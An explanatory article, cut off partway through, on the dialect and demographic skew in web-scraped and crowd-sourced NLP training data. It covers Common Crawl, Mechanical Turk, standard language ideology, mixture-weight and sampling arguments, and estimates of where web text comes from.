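# Do NLP training corpora contain a standard or neutral language? Dialect and demographic skew in web-scraped and crowd-sourced data

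## How are training corpora collected, and what is a standard language?

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Its applications include machine translation, speech recognition, search and chatbots. Most of them now use language models, programs that estimate how probable a word is given the text before or around it. A model learns these estimates from a training corpus, a collection of text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text by training on a very large corpus. In post-training, it learns from much smaller sets of instructions, example answers and human or machine judgements about which of two answers is better.

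Pretraining needs more text than anyone could commission, so developers take what they can find on the web. Post-training needs text and judgements made to order, and developers have bought much of this from online workers paid by the task. They seldom say what kind of language these sources contain. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2025) observe in *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling* that descriptions rarely go beyond phrases such as "a broad swath of internet data". In 2021, the computational linguist Anna Rogers rejected the idea that so much text must average out to ordinary, neutral English. Whether she was right depends on how developers gather the text and on what "standard" and "neutral" mean.

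### Text from the web

A web crawler is a program that downloads a page, collects the links on it and follows them to other pages. The Common Crawl Foundation has run one since 2008 and publishes every scan as an open archive. A typical scan takes about two weeks, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). The October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages by Common Crawl's count.

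Much of a raw archive is useless for training, including menus, advertisements, error messages and duplicate pages. Developers therefore use rules and classifiers to choose which pages to keep. Google researchers made C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, this way from a single crawl of April 2019. FineWeb, which the company Hugging Face released in 2024, draws on 96 crawls and contains about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers use such corpora for pretraining. According to a 2024 Mozilla Foundation report cited by Common Crawl, 64 per cent of 47 language models were trained on at least one filtered version of Common Crawl's archive. Filtered Common Crawl text supplied more than 80 per cent of the tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

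No complete list of web pages exists, and Common Crawl's crawler cannot fetch everything, so it collects only a selection. It ranks sites by harmonic centrality, which is high for a site that many others can reach in few clicks, and visits high-scoring sites more often. In a mailing-list exchange, Thompson and Skrenta's *CC as % of the web?* (2025), Common Crawl's Rich Skrenta described the aim as skimming "some useful cream" off the addresses the crawler has discovered, and called the result "by no means comprehensive". The foundation publishes counts of pages, sites and languages for each crawl, but *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) points out that these figures describe the archive and do not model what the crawler is sampling. Because each archive has an index, a researcher can draw a sound random sample of its pages, but the index does not show how the archive relates to the web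 or to the people who speak a language.

### Text and labels from paid workers

Developers use human-written answers and human rankings to teach a model to answer questions and carry out instructions, because predicting web text does not teach this by itself. Systems built for a single task also need human labels, such as whether a product review is favourable or hostile. People who label, rate or rank data are called annotators. Many annotators have been crowd workers, whom customers pay per task through an online platform. Amazon advertised its own platform as a place to collect annotations for training language-processing systems.

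That platform, Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), was the best known of its kind. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) reported that the 21-year-old platform was closing, and Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) give the date as 30 September 2026. Other platforms and contracting firms continue to do this work, and datasets that MTurk workers wrote or labelled are still in circulation.

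A job on MTurk began when the customer, or "requester", posted a Human Intelligence Task (HIT), a self-contained question such as whether a sentence is rude, with instructions, a time limit and a reward. A worker found it in the listing, accepted it and submitted an answer. According to Amazon's *FAQs*, the requester then had 30 days to approve the answer and pay, or to reject it. Where opinions might differ, the requester could put the same HIT to several workers, and each worker's answer counted as one assignment. Requesters set the reward and also paid Amazon a fee, which its *Pricing* page lists as 20 per cent of the reward, plus another 20 per cent for a HIT with ten or more assignments. Ten opinions on one sentence at five cents each therefore cost 70 cents.

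Requesters could know very little about the people they hired. Unless they set a requirement, a task was open to every active worker on the platform. Amazon's *Selecting eligible workers* describes five ready-made requirements, none of which concerns language: the number of tasks a worker had completed, the share that requesters had approved, location by country or US state, a "Masters" badge for sustained good performance, and willingness to see adult content. Requiring a location in the United States admitted anyone located there, regardless of the language or dialect they grew up speaking. The approval rate, for which Amazon gives 95 per cent as an example, reflected requesters' satisfaction with earlier work of any sort, and a worker with fewer than 100 submissions counted as having a rate of 100 per cent. A requester who thought of dialect beforehand could create a custom qualification,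 or look for a suitable group among those that Amazon had formed from optional profile questions.

### Variety, dialect, register and standard

Linguists call any recognisable form of a language a variety. The term lets them avoid political disputes, such as whether Scots is a dialect of English or a separate language. Grieve and colleagues classify varieties by what gives rise to them. A dialect depends on the speaker's social background. For example, British speakers say *boot* for the part of a car that Americans call the *trunk*. A register depends on the situation, so the same person writes differently in a job application and in a message to a sister. Varieties also differ by period, and these criteria can be combined. Twentieth-century Scottish novels by women are one variety, and present-day conversation in Canadian French is another.

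A standard language is the variety that schools, publishers and governments treat as correct. "I am usually in my office at 7.30" is standard American English. *Language technology practitioners as language managers* (Markl and McNulty, 2022) gives the example "I be in my office at 7.30", which has the same meaning but is not standard. It follows a rule of African American Language (AAL), the variety that many, though not all, African Americans use. In AAL, an unchanged *be* marks a habit, for which standard English needs an adverb such as "usually".

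Sociolinguists hold that nothing in the grammar or sound of a variety makes it the standard. According to Markl and McNulty, the speech of powerful groups gains prestige from their power, and then grammarians codify it and schools teach it. The linguist Emily Bender calls the status of a standard "a question of power" in her lecture slides *Societal Impacts of Language Technology* (2024). Changes over time and differences between countries fit this view. In the Netherlands, pronunciations of certain diphthongs that depart from the older norm are gaining prestige, according to *Seeking Systematicity in Variation*, although the sounds themselves have not improved. Speakers in Luxembourg have favourable attitudes to their local vernacular, while speakers in Belgium prefer Standard German to dialects of the same family. *Ethnic minorities' language attitudes toward heritage dialects and official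 standard languages* attributes this contrast to Luxembourg's standard being home-grown and close to the vernacular, while Belgium's is imported. Linguistic distance plays some part in that explanation, so the example is weaker evidence than the Dutch one, but it still shows that closely related varieties can differ considerably in status.

A standard has features of its own, recorded in dictionaries and grammars, and codification tends to make it more uniform than uncodified speech. It is also useful because people from distant regions have all learned it. Sociolinguists deny that these advantages existed before the variety became the standard, or that they make other varieties defective. *When dialects collide* notes that higher-status groups favour standard forms, especially in formal settings. Non-standard speech can also carry prestige, though official institutions do not recognise it.

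Standard language ideology is the belief that a language has one correct, uniform form and that everything else is a departure from it. For example, *Grammar tests, de facto policy and pedagogical coercion in England's primary schools* describes official guidance that lists non-standard constructions as incorrect and accepts only British conventions as answers. An English pupil can therefore lose a mark for a form that an American teacher would accept. Markl and McNulty stress that such beliefs pass for common sense, and that people act on them without noticing. In their view, developers who choose data for a speech recogniser are making language policy, whether or not they have thought about it.

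### Convenience samples and planned corpora

Many linguists in effect treat a language variety as a population of texts and a corpus as a sample from it. A convenience sample is one that was collected because it was easy to get and whose relation to a defined population is unknown. Web corpora are convenience samples because they contain whatever text a crawler could reach and a filter let through. Crowd-sourced data usually is too, because it comes from whoever accepted the task.

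For the British National Corpus (BNC), about 100 million words of late twentieth-century British English, the compilers instead decided what to include before they collected it. The *BNC User Reference Guide* sets out the plan. Three-quarters of the written samples were to be informative and one quarter imaginative. Books were to supply 60 per cent and periodicals 30 per cent, and the rest was to come from other material, such as leaflets, letters and school essays. Informative texts had to date from 1975 or later, and imaginative ones from 1960 or later. The compilers chose half the books at random from a catalogue of books in print and the other half to fill the quotas. They wanted newspapers from different regions, and included *The Scotsman* and the *Belfast Telegraph*.

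To collect everyday speech, the compilers of the British National Corpus used a method from social surveys. Market researchers recruited 124 adults, aiming for equal numbers of men and women and an even spread across six age groups and four social classes. Each recruit carried a tape recorder for up to a week and logged every conversation. The recruits lived in 38 places across the country, and the compilers recorded participants' age, sex, accent and occupation where they could, according to *Creating the BNC*. A separate part of the corpus covers lectures, sermons, council meetings, sports commentary and other speech that few people produce but many hear.

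Despite its planned design, the British National Corpus is not a representative cross-section of Britain. Speech makes up only a tenth of the corpus because transcription is expensive, though the compilers agreed that the ideal share would be much higher. Imaginative writing accounts for just under 19 per cent of the written words. In the recorded conversations, recruits from the managerial and professional classes account for 32 per cent of the words, and those from the lowest class group for 15 per cent. Publishers in the south of the country supplied two-thirds of the written part, and the author's age is unknown for 75 per cent of the written words. These figures come from the corpus's own records, so users can see how it is skewed and how much of its authorship is unknown, which they cannot do with a few billion web pages collected without such records.

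### Three meanings of "neutral"

People who call a corpus neutral may mean that it is unmarked, representative or acceptable. A corpus can have one of these properties without the others.

Unmarked text gives no clue to the writer's region or social group, and news-agency prose comes close to this. But whether text seems unmarked depends on the reader. A sentence that uses *boot* for the trunk of a car sounds British to a reader in Chicago but not to one in Leeds. Speakers of a standard are especially likely to think their own usage is free of dialect, because schools taught it to them as simply the language. Grieve and colleagues list standards as varieties of language, alongside slangs and jargons.

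A representative corpus reflects everyone who uses the language. It would contain a lot of marked text, because it would have to include language from Glasgow and Lagos as well as from news agencies. Its compilers must also decide what to represent. The BNC's compilers distinguished the language people produce from the language they receive. Few people write for publication but many read their work, so a written corpus weighted by production would lean towards letters and memos, and one weighted by reception towards books and newspapers. It is also not obvious that each group's share of the corpus should match its share of the population. The BNC's compilers sought equal numbers from each social class, and Markl and McNulty argue that speech recognisers need balanced data from different groups, because proportional data can leave a small group badly served.

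Text is acceptable if no reader objects to its wording, but it may still be marked. An American reading a London newspaper, for example, notices *colour* but doesn't object to it. Publishers and companies that want to offend nobody generally choose the standard because most of their readers learned to expect it, which is reasonable for a manual or a public notice. However, readers accept the standard because of the same schooling and prestige that gave it its position, and their acceptance doesn't show who is represented. A corpus made up entirely of standard prose would exclude "I be in my office at 7.30", even if no reader complained.

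## Can a corpus without a sampling plan contain a neutral language?

A planned corpus such as the British National Corpus comes with a description of its contents, but most training corpora do not. *Changing the World by Changing the Data* (Rogers, 2021) argues that the lack of a description does not make a corpus's language neutral, even if nobody selected a dialect. The paper makes this point as part of a defence of data curation, which means making deliberate choices about what goes into a dataset.

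### From variation to an unidentified mixture

Rogers starts from how linguists study a person or social group. They collect a representative body of speech and examine which constructions the speakers use, what they talk about, what they take for granted and what they leave unsaid. Because the results differ between individuals and between groups, she concludes that there is no "language in general". A linguist can still speak of British English as a whole, but needs a sample that covers its parts. A corpus of British English made only from London texts would misrepresent the language and social make-up of the rest of the country.

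Training corpora are samples too. The people who wrote the text had dialects, habits and values, even if a crawler gathered it and no developer considered who they were. For this reason, Rogers counts using a convenience sample as an act of curation. Datasets seldom record the writers' backgrounds or dialects, and a crowd worker's location does not reveal them, but the text still reflects those dialects. The developer has, in her words, "some kind of interpolation from the mixture of signals" in data about which little is known.

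Rogers makes this argument conceptually and does not measure the dialects in any corpus. She establishes that a lack of information about a corpus's writers is not evidence that its language is neutral. An undocumented corpus is not necessarily skewed, because a haphazard collection could match its population by luck. Statistically, though, a large corpus would need a great deal of luck to do so.

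### A definite variety that nobody has described

According to Grieve and colleagues, a language model always models the variety that its corpus represents, even if nobody knows which variety that is or the corpus represents it badly. If a variety is a population of texts, any set of texts belongs to some variety, at least the "smallest common variety" that includes all of them. For instance, a handful of emails and conversations collected in Great Britain represents British English, though poorly. Grieve and colleagues trace many faults of language models to a mismatch between the variety in the corpus and the one the developer wanted.

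A corpus can be both a definite variety and an interpolation. The population behind Google's C4, for example, is definite, since it consists of the English pages from a single crawl that passed the filters. That population contains the varieties of many groups and situations, in proportions that nobody set. Grieve and colleagues describe varieties as nested, with English containing American English and American English containing regional dialects. So a corpus can represent one variety at the widest level and a mixture at the next level down. Their thesis is about the population the text came from, and Rogers's phrase describes what that population contains.

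The thesis is less informative than it sounds, because it holds for every corpus by definition. Taken literally, the smallest population that contains a set of texts is the set itself. Someone has to decide which wider population the texts should represent, and nobody can check that decision without records. "Variety" also suggests people who share habits of speech, but no community writes in the proportions found in C4, so "interpolation" is a better word for that mixture.

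Rogers's denial that the result is an abstract "standard" language also needs qualification, because a web corpus may well consist mostly of standard prose. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), which concerns an urban youth variety of Dutch, describes language models as products of a narrow set of standard varieties. It cites Grieve and colleagues to connect this skew with the models' weaker performance in other varieties. But these standards belong to particular places. American and British publishers follow different ones, and a corpus that contains both has no overarching standard.

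In *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (2021), Csaba Veres proposes replacing the term "language model" with "corpus model". Bias in a model of a language may surprise people, he argues, but differently biased corpora will obviously produce differently biased models. Grindrod disagrees in *Modelling Language* (2024) and thinks that a language model can serve as a scientific model of a public language, meaning the conventions that a community shares. The model is more than a compressed copy of its corpus, because post-training moves it away from the pretraining corpus and developers judge it on tests that they try to keep out of that corpus. They also use techniques that discourage the model from fitting every detail of its training text.

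That is a fair reply to Veres, but it does not show that the language is neutral. A model still generalises from the texts of particular writers, and later training adds other people's texts and judgements. Grindrod also cites the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who describes public language as a mass of overlapping conventions that cluster in communities. Millikan doubts that any notion of "English" picks out a single community of speakers. If she is right, even a perfect model of public language would represent many clusters of conventions.

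### Interpolation as a weighted mixture

In language modelling, "linear interpolation" is an established name for a weighted average of probabilities, and this sense makes Rogers's word precise. Suppose that a corpus contains text in several varieties, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let wₖ be the share of variety k, with all the shares adding up to 1, and let pₖ(x) be the probability of a piece of text x in that variety. The corpus as a whole then follows the mixture

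p(x) = Σₖ wₖ pₖ(x).

A phrase's probability in the corpus is its average probability across the varieties, weighted by each variety's share of the corpus.

In *What "language" is a language model a model of?*, Trott imagines a corpus of 60 per cent Wikipedia articles, 20 per cent news reports going back to 1987 and 20 per cent social media posts. These components are registers, but one could equally divide the same texts by the writer's country, or split the social media posts by platform. With an undocumented corpus, nobody knows the proportions or the language of each component, and nobody has settled which components to distinguish.

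The formula also shows when a corpus can be neutral. If every variety gives a piece of text the same probability, the weights make no difference, because they add up to 1. British and American writers agree on most words in most sentences, so the balance between the two matters mainly for the words on which they differ.

As an invented example, imagined figures of 75 per cent American and 25 per cent British text show how a majority spelling can take over, if Americans always write "color" and British writers always write "colour". (*How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) examines the real prevalence of American English in training data.) A model that has learned this mixture exactly, and has no context indicating which variety to use, gives "color" a probability of 0.75. How often users see "color" depends on how the system picks its words. If it samples each word according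 to its probability, "color" appears 75 per cent of the time. If it always picks the most likely word, "color" appears 100 per cent of the time and "colour" never appears, even though the model has learned the British share correctly.

Often the text so far contains a clue. Suppose the prompt includes one word that is ten times as likely in British text as in American text. Bayes' rule starts with each variety's share of the corpus, multiplies it by the relative probability of the clue in that variety, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The British figure is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 and the American figure is 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. The British share therefore rises from 25 per cent to 2.5 out of 3.25, or about 77 per cent, and a system that picks the most likely word will write "colour" every time.

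Starting odds matter more for a small variety. The table shows the same calculation for British shares of 25 and 2 per cent, assuming the clues are independent and equally strong.

| Clues in the context | British probability if the corpus share is 25% | British probability if the corpus share is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 2% |
| One | 77% | 17% |
| Two | 97% | 67% |

If the variety that uses "colour" has a 2 per cent share, "color" is still the likelier spelling after one clue, and "colour" becomes likelier only after a second. A writer from a thinly represented group therefore has to signal their variety more strongly to get an answer in it. If a variety has no share, no clue is strong enough, because each clue multiplies a starting value of zero.

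An ideal model of this corpus would keep to one variety within each document. Once "color" is in the context, the forms that follow will be American as well. Canadians, however, commonly combine the British spelling "colour" with the American word "trunk". If no document in the corpus contains that pair, an ideal model will not produce it, whatever the weights. This is a problem for Grieve and colleagues' suggestion that developers without data for a dialect could train on a combination of the dialects it falls between. By the formula, the resulting model would write each document in one of the neighbouring dialects. Any intermediate usage would have to come from the way the network generalises, and only an experiment could show that it does.

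### How well trained models separate their sources

The calculation assumes that a trained network behaves like an ideal statistician. Two experiments with artificial data suggest that it can come close. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes an invented encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of author. The first type believed one set of propositions, the second believed a different set, and the third believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Each article consisted of ten propositions by a single author, with nothing to indicate the author's type.

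Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles and had it generate more. Like the originals, the generated articles contradicted one another as a collection, but 31 per cent were consistent with the first type of author, 33 per cent with the second, and the remaining 36 per cent only with the third. The network had learned the mixture of types, and its internal state also distinguished between them, since a simple classifier could use that state at the fifth token of an article to identify the author's type with 98 per cent accuracy.

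The experiment counts against one part of Rogers's argument. She writes that a corpus represents a certain "picture of the world" and that developers train a system to encode that view. But authors who contradict each other don't share a single picture, and Andreas sees no reason to expect that a model trained on their text will, as a whole, hold any particular belief. The model learns many pictures and how common each one is.

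Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, compared transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, with the exact Bayesian predictor, which is the best possible. They generated each sequence of symbols from one of three families of random sources, chosen with equal probability, and did not tell the network which one. The Bayesian predictor averages the three families' predictions, weighting each by how probable that family is given the sequence so far. After four symbols, the larger transformers fell short of this predictor by only 0.005 bits per symbol in one training run and 0.003 in another.

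Feder and Urbanke also tested networks on a kind of source missing from their training data. Longer sequences did not fix the resulting errors. In one setting, the networks still lost 2.31 bits per symbol after 1,024 symbols, close to the 2.24 that the theory predicted. Context helped a network distinguish among the sources in its training data, but could not make up for a missing one.

Human varieties overlap much more than these artificial sources, and the evidence from chat models is less encouraging. In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected Reddit posts and YouTube captions and sorted them by topic, using poverty and frugality to represent lower socioeconomic status and hobbies such as golf and sailing to represent higher status. They then gave GPT-5 and three open models the first 25 words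 of each text and asked for the rest. On 94 measures of style, the models adapted only slightly to the community. When the prompt stated the writer's status, all four exaggerated the group's style. On Reddit, for instance, they gave lower-status writers even shorter words than those writers use.

Topic is only a rough guide to status, and 25 words may contain few clues. Post-training had also altered these models, so their output does not reflect the web mixture alone. Even so, Bassignana and colleagues give good reason to doubt that a model will pick up a user's variety just because an ideal model could. Where clues are absent or too weak, the variety with the most weight in the training mixture becomes the default. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* traces a lean towards American English from the corpora to the models' output.

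A default can also reinforce itself. Rogers points out that people learn from the language they encounter, that more and more of this language will be synthetic, and that some of the synthetic text may end up in later training data. In the spelling example, suppose that the system always picks the most likely word and that its output makes up a tenth of the next corpus. If the rest, written by people, keeps the old proportions, the American share still rises from 75 to 77.5 per cent.

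### Is a very large corpus still a sample?

An anonymous reviewer of Rogers's paper objected that training sets had become so large that they were no longer samples but "the entire data universe". She replies that the text developers collect falls far short of everything that people say and write. It should fall short, because recording all speech would be unethical and often illegal. The text they do collect is uneven, because people differ in their access to technology and in their power to defend their privacy and copyright, and much writing sits on closed platforms such as Facebook.

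Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows how to calculate what a large non-random sample is worth. The result concerns the estimation of an average over a population, for example the proportion of all English texts that use the spelling "colour". Three quantities determine the error exactly:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here f is the fraction of the population that is in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the feature across the population, and ρ is the correlation between having the feature and being in the sample. ρ is close to zero if inclusion has nothing to do with spelling, and positive if texts with "colour" are more likely to be included.

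A simple random sample of n texts from a large population has a typical error of σ/√n. Setting the two errors equal and solving for n gives the effective sample size, the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate:

n_eff ≈ [f/(1 − f)] / ρ².

With f = 0.5 and ρ = 0.05, this is 1/0.0025, or 400. A collection of half of all existing texts, even if it held billions, would estimate the average no better than 400 texts drawn at random.

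A small difference in collection rates can produce a correlation of 0.05. Suppose that half of all texts use "colour" and half use "color", and that a collector obtains 52.5 per cent of the "colour" texts and 47.5 per cent of the "color" texts. The collector will conclude that 52.5 per cent of all texts use "colour", an error of 2.5 percentage points, which is also the typical error of a random sample of 400. A random sample ten times as large would cut that error by about two-thirds, but collecting more texts in the same proportions would not reduce the collector's error.

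Meng's main example is the 2016 American presidential election. In a large survey, the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it was about −0.005. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 1 per cent of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, give an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400. The usual margin of error does not include bias and shrinks as the sample grows, so more data can make people more confident in a wrong estimate.

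Near-complete coverage would solve the problem. According to *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a blog discussion of such surveys, a 99 per cent sample gives almost no error even if it is somewhat biased, but below this level even a small bias is very hard to overcome. With ρ still at 0.05, increasing f from 50 to 99 per cent raises the effective sample size from 400 to 39,600.

Meng's results also imply that an undocumented corpus can match random sampling only if ρ is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the population size. For the 140 million Americans who voted in 2016, ρ would have to be about 0.00008. A generally neutral corpus would need a correlation of this order for every feature anyone might want to measure, and Meng thinks a sample without random selection would need a miracle to achieve it. No one can check this from the sample alone, because it contains no information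 about what was left out.

The result does not fully transfer to language models. Meng leaves its extension beyond averages as an open problem, and predicting a word from its context is a different task from estimating one average. The result applies most directly to the weights in the mixture, because the share of texts in a given variety is an average. More data does, however, help a model learn each variety. If, hypothetically, 1 per cent of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens came from a minority variety, that would be 150 billion tokens, more than a thousand times the size of the British National Corpus. A huge corpus can therefore teach a model a great deal about a minority variety and still give it a wrong estimate of how common that variety is.

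Applying the formula also requires specifying which population the corpus is supposed to represent. If that population is whatever the developer collected, f is 1 and the error is zero. The reviewer's objection is correct in that sense, but only about the corpus itself.

Grieve and colleagues suspect that larger corpora help mainly because they contain more varieties of language, and they predict that adding data will stop improving models when it stops adding varieties. As evidence they cite GPT-3, which outperforms GPT-J, an open model with a similar design and, they presume, less carefully chosen data. But GPT-3 also has nearly thirty times as many parameters, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the data.

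### Should a model reflect language as people use it?

Calls for careful data selection can look like calls to clean up the language, and Goldberg (2021), in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, objected on these grounds to a paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. He thought it one-sided to ask for models of the world as it ought to be, when there are good reasons to want a model of language as it is. Slurs are part of English, and a system trained without them cannot recognise abuse. Scholars who study a society through its texts need the prejudices left in, and a program that writes fiction may need profanity. Goldberg asked only that both kinds of model count as legitimate, and he agreed that size alone does not guarantee diverse data.

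Rogers accepts the argument but adds the condition that the corpus must be a representative sample of the usage in question. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, was trained on web pages that Reddit users had shared. She is willing to treat this corpus as representative of the world view of Reddit users, though not of people in general, but even that is generous. Reddit users picked these pages but did not write most of them, so the corpus is better evidence of what they read than of how they write.

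Goldberg makes two different demands without distinguishing them. In one passage he wants models to reflect language "as it is being used in a training corpus", and in another, language as people actually use it. Any competent model meets the first demand. The second requires a sample of actual usage, and a commenter on his page asked whether a model trained on unaltered web text would meet it. In practice, developers filter the text. As Veres points out in *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language*, people who want actual usage will find it hard to justify removing "low quality" writing, because that is usage too.

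A faithful corpus would not guarantee faithful output either. In the spelling example, the model had the right proportions and still wrote "color" every time. Many developers want a system that performs a task, and a corpus that represents ordinary usage may suit that purpose poorly. In Rogers's example, people mostly ask about the time and the weather in daily life, so a representative sample of their questions would make poor training data for question answering. The demand for "language as used" is reasonable for descriptive research, but such research depends above all on a sampling plan.

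### Who decides the right mixture?

Rogers also considers the complaint that no dataset can be perfect. A few words and constructions are very common and most are rare, so natural text can never offer strong evidence of everything. She cites an experiment in which a model learned English irregular verbs from fewer than 10 million tokens but, after 30 billion, still performed poorly on "island effects", restrictions on which part of a sentence a question can ask about. She answers that improvement does not require perfection, and the British National Corpus, which is imperfect but documented, supports her. Anyone who makes this complaint gives up the claim that existing corpora are neutral and disputes only whether better ones are possible.

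The objection that no correct composition exists is harder to answer. Neither linguistics nor social science can supply a definitive list of the groups and values that a corpus should represent. For example, people face discrimination over skin tone in both India and the United States, but skin tone stands for race in the United States and for ethnicity, caste and class in India. Categories designed for American data would therefore fit Indian data badly. Rogers accepts all of this and sees it as a reason not to impose one set of choices on everyone. She asks developers to document their choices so that users can judge them.

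No single set of mixture weights is right for every purpose. Weighting by population, by readership or equally by group each has merits, and each gives a model different starting odds. Grieve and colleagues want a corpus to reflect both the size and the distinctiveness of each dialect, but these aims conflict when a distinctive dialect has few speakers. They also suggest giving extra weight to groups that society has disadvantaged.

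If no weights are right for every purpose, no corpus is neutral for every purpose, so the objection strengthens Rogers's conclusion. It also gives developers no reason to avoid choosing weights, because every corpus has them, and if developers do not choose them, the crawler, the filters and the supply of willing workers determine them.

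## Which places and people does web-scraped text come from?

Even if nobody chose the proportions of text from different places and people in a corpus, researchers can try to estimate them afterwards. Few web pages show where their writers live, so researchers use indirect clues, such as the server's location, the ending of the web address or the owner's self-description. A country's estimated share can be many times larger with one clue than with another.

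### Server locations in C4

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, drew 175,000 web addresses at random from C4 and looked up the country of each server. The United States hosted 51.3 per cent of the pages. India, Pakistan, Nigeria and the Philippines have the next-largest English-speaking populations, according to the list they used, with many tens of millions of speakers each. India hosted only 3.4 per cent as many pages as the United States (about 3,000 pages, or 1.7 per cent of the sample), the Philippines 0.1 per cent, Pakistan 0.06 per cent and Nigeria 0.03 per cent (about 27 pages). Even if India had just 50 million English speakers, a deliberately low guess, they would equal about 15 per cent of the American population, more than four times the 3.4 per cent ratio for pages.

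Server location is a poor guide to where a text was written, as Dodge and colleagues acknowledge. Many sites rent space in distant data centres, so a Lagos newspaper hosted on a server in Virginia counts as American. Some providers also keep copies of a page in several countries.

Some of the English on web pages comes from machine translation rather than from an English speaker. Google's patent archive supplies more text to C4 than any other site, and more than a tenth of its patents in the corpus come from patent offices that require filings in a language other than English, such as Japanese or Chinese. Google uses machine translation to produce English versions of such patents.

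### Self-descriptions and web addresses

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) estimated where websites come from using what their owners write about themselves. They collected 10.3 million English-language sites with an "about" page from Common Crawl archives of 2020 to 2023, used a program to find place names, and assigned each site to the country it mentioned most often. This gave a country for 6.5 million sites. The United States has 3.0 million (46 per cent), the United Kingdom 803,000, India 335,000, Canada 306,000 and Australia 269,000. Singapore has 31,000 and Nigeria 30,000, although Nigeria has more than thirty times Singapore's population.

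Dodge and colleagues found three Nigerian pages for every 10,000 American ones in C4, while Lucy and colleagues found about a hundred Nigerian websites for every 10,000 American ones. Foreign hosting probably explains much of the gap, although one count covers pages and the other sites, and C4 had already passed through filters that included a blocklist of words.

Websites' descriptions of themselves can also mislead about where their text comes from. When Lucy and colleagues checked 200 "about" pages by hand, roughly a fifth of the sites with an identifiable country were not from the country they mentioned most. Travel is the most common topic among sites linked to North Africa, and a tour operator's page may be written for foreigners and be poor evidence of how local people write.

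*FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026), the largest and newest attempt, uses only web addresses to look for the region of each of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2. The program checks for a country ending such as .fr, a folder such as /uk/, or a site that the team had already linked to a country from older crawls. It found a region for 25.6 per cent of the documents. British English is the largest group with a known language and region, with 1.33 billion documents. This doesn't show that Britons write more of the web than Americans do, because British sites often end in .uk, while most American sites end in .com, which belongs to no country.

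Al Ghussin and colleagues also found that, of the labels they were most confident in, 21.9 per cent matched the country of the server and 41.4 per cent matched the region declared in the page's code. They advise against reading any of these labels as the author's location. In about a third of the language-region combinations they studied in detail, a single web domain supplied more than half the documents.

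*Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora* (Dunn and Adams, 2020) compares regions' shares of web text with their shares of the world's population. The text is 16.65 billion words in many languages, taken from 2014 to 2017 Common Crawl pages with country-code domains. South Asia has 23.3 per cent of the world's people but supplied 2.7 per cent of the words. Sub-Saharan Africa has 10.1 per cent of the people and supplied 2.6 per cent of the words. Eastern Europe has 2.4 per cent of the people and supplied 27.4 per cent of the words.

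Some of the geographic skew in Dunn and Adams's corpus comes from their method. They had to discard .com addresses, which leaves North America with an implausible 1.4 per cent of the words and inflates the share of countries that make heavy use of their own domains, such as .ee for Estonia. Estonian, which has about a million speakers, makes up 1.7 per cent of the corpus, nearly as much as Arabic at 2.0 per cent. Unequal internet access explains part of the remaining skew. The correlation between a country's population and its number of words is 0.39, and it rises to 0.49 when Dunn and Adams adjust population for internet use.

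The countries' shares of this web text had almost no correlation (0.05) with their shares of a large collection of tweets. A developer who switches from web pages to social media therefore changes which places the text comes from, as well as its register.

### The people behind the pages

Lucy and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish personal websites from those of organisations, and it assigned three-quarters to organisations. Businesses and public bodies tend to publish edited prose, which fits the view that web corpora consist largely of standard varieties. However, Lucy and colleagues did not measure dialect.

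About 2 million of the 2.6 million individuals describe themselves by a role. Artist, director, designer and photographer are among the five most common roles, and 1.1 million sites mention an occupation in the arts, design, entertainment, sport or media. People who need a public portfolio are therefore much more visible than people such as drivers or farm workers. Lucy and colleagues did not try to identify race or gender, because few people state them on such pages and guesses could be wrong.

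*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists the sites that appear most often in Common Crawl as of December 2025, including blogspot.com, wikipedia.org, ebay.com, the fan-encyclopedia host fandom.com and the European Union's europa.eu. The paper also describes the text as "disproportionately produced by younger men", but it takes this from earlier work, including a 2021 analysis by Luccioni and Viviano, which is about undesirable content rather than authorship.

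Figures for particular sites are more specific but old. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (Bender et al., 2021) cites a 2016 Pew Research Center survey in which 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men and 64 per cent were aged 18 to 29. It also cites surveys in which women and girls made up 8.8 to 15 per cent of Wikipedia's editors. Reddit users selected the pages in GPT-2's corpus by linking to them, so the Reddit figures describe who chose those pages, not who wrote them. Neither set of figures covers dialect or home country.

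According to *Alignment Debt* (2025), North America and Western Europe account for a large share of the Wikipedia articles about specific places, and much of Africa has few. This is indirect evidence of where writers live, since someone in London can write about Lagos.

### Counting American and British forms

Another approach is to examine the language itself instead of the writer's location. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Mir Tafseer Nayeem and Davood Rafiei compiled 1,813 pairs of matching American and British forms. Of these, 1,538 differ in spelling, such as *traveler* and *traveller*, and 275 are different words, such as *flashlight* and *torch*. For each pair, they counted both forms in a corpus and calculated the American share of the total. If *color* occurs 300 times and *colour* 100 times, the share is 75 per cent. They then combined the shares for each corpus.

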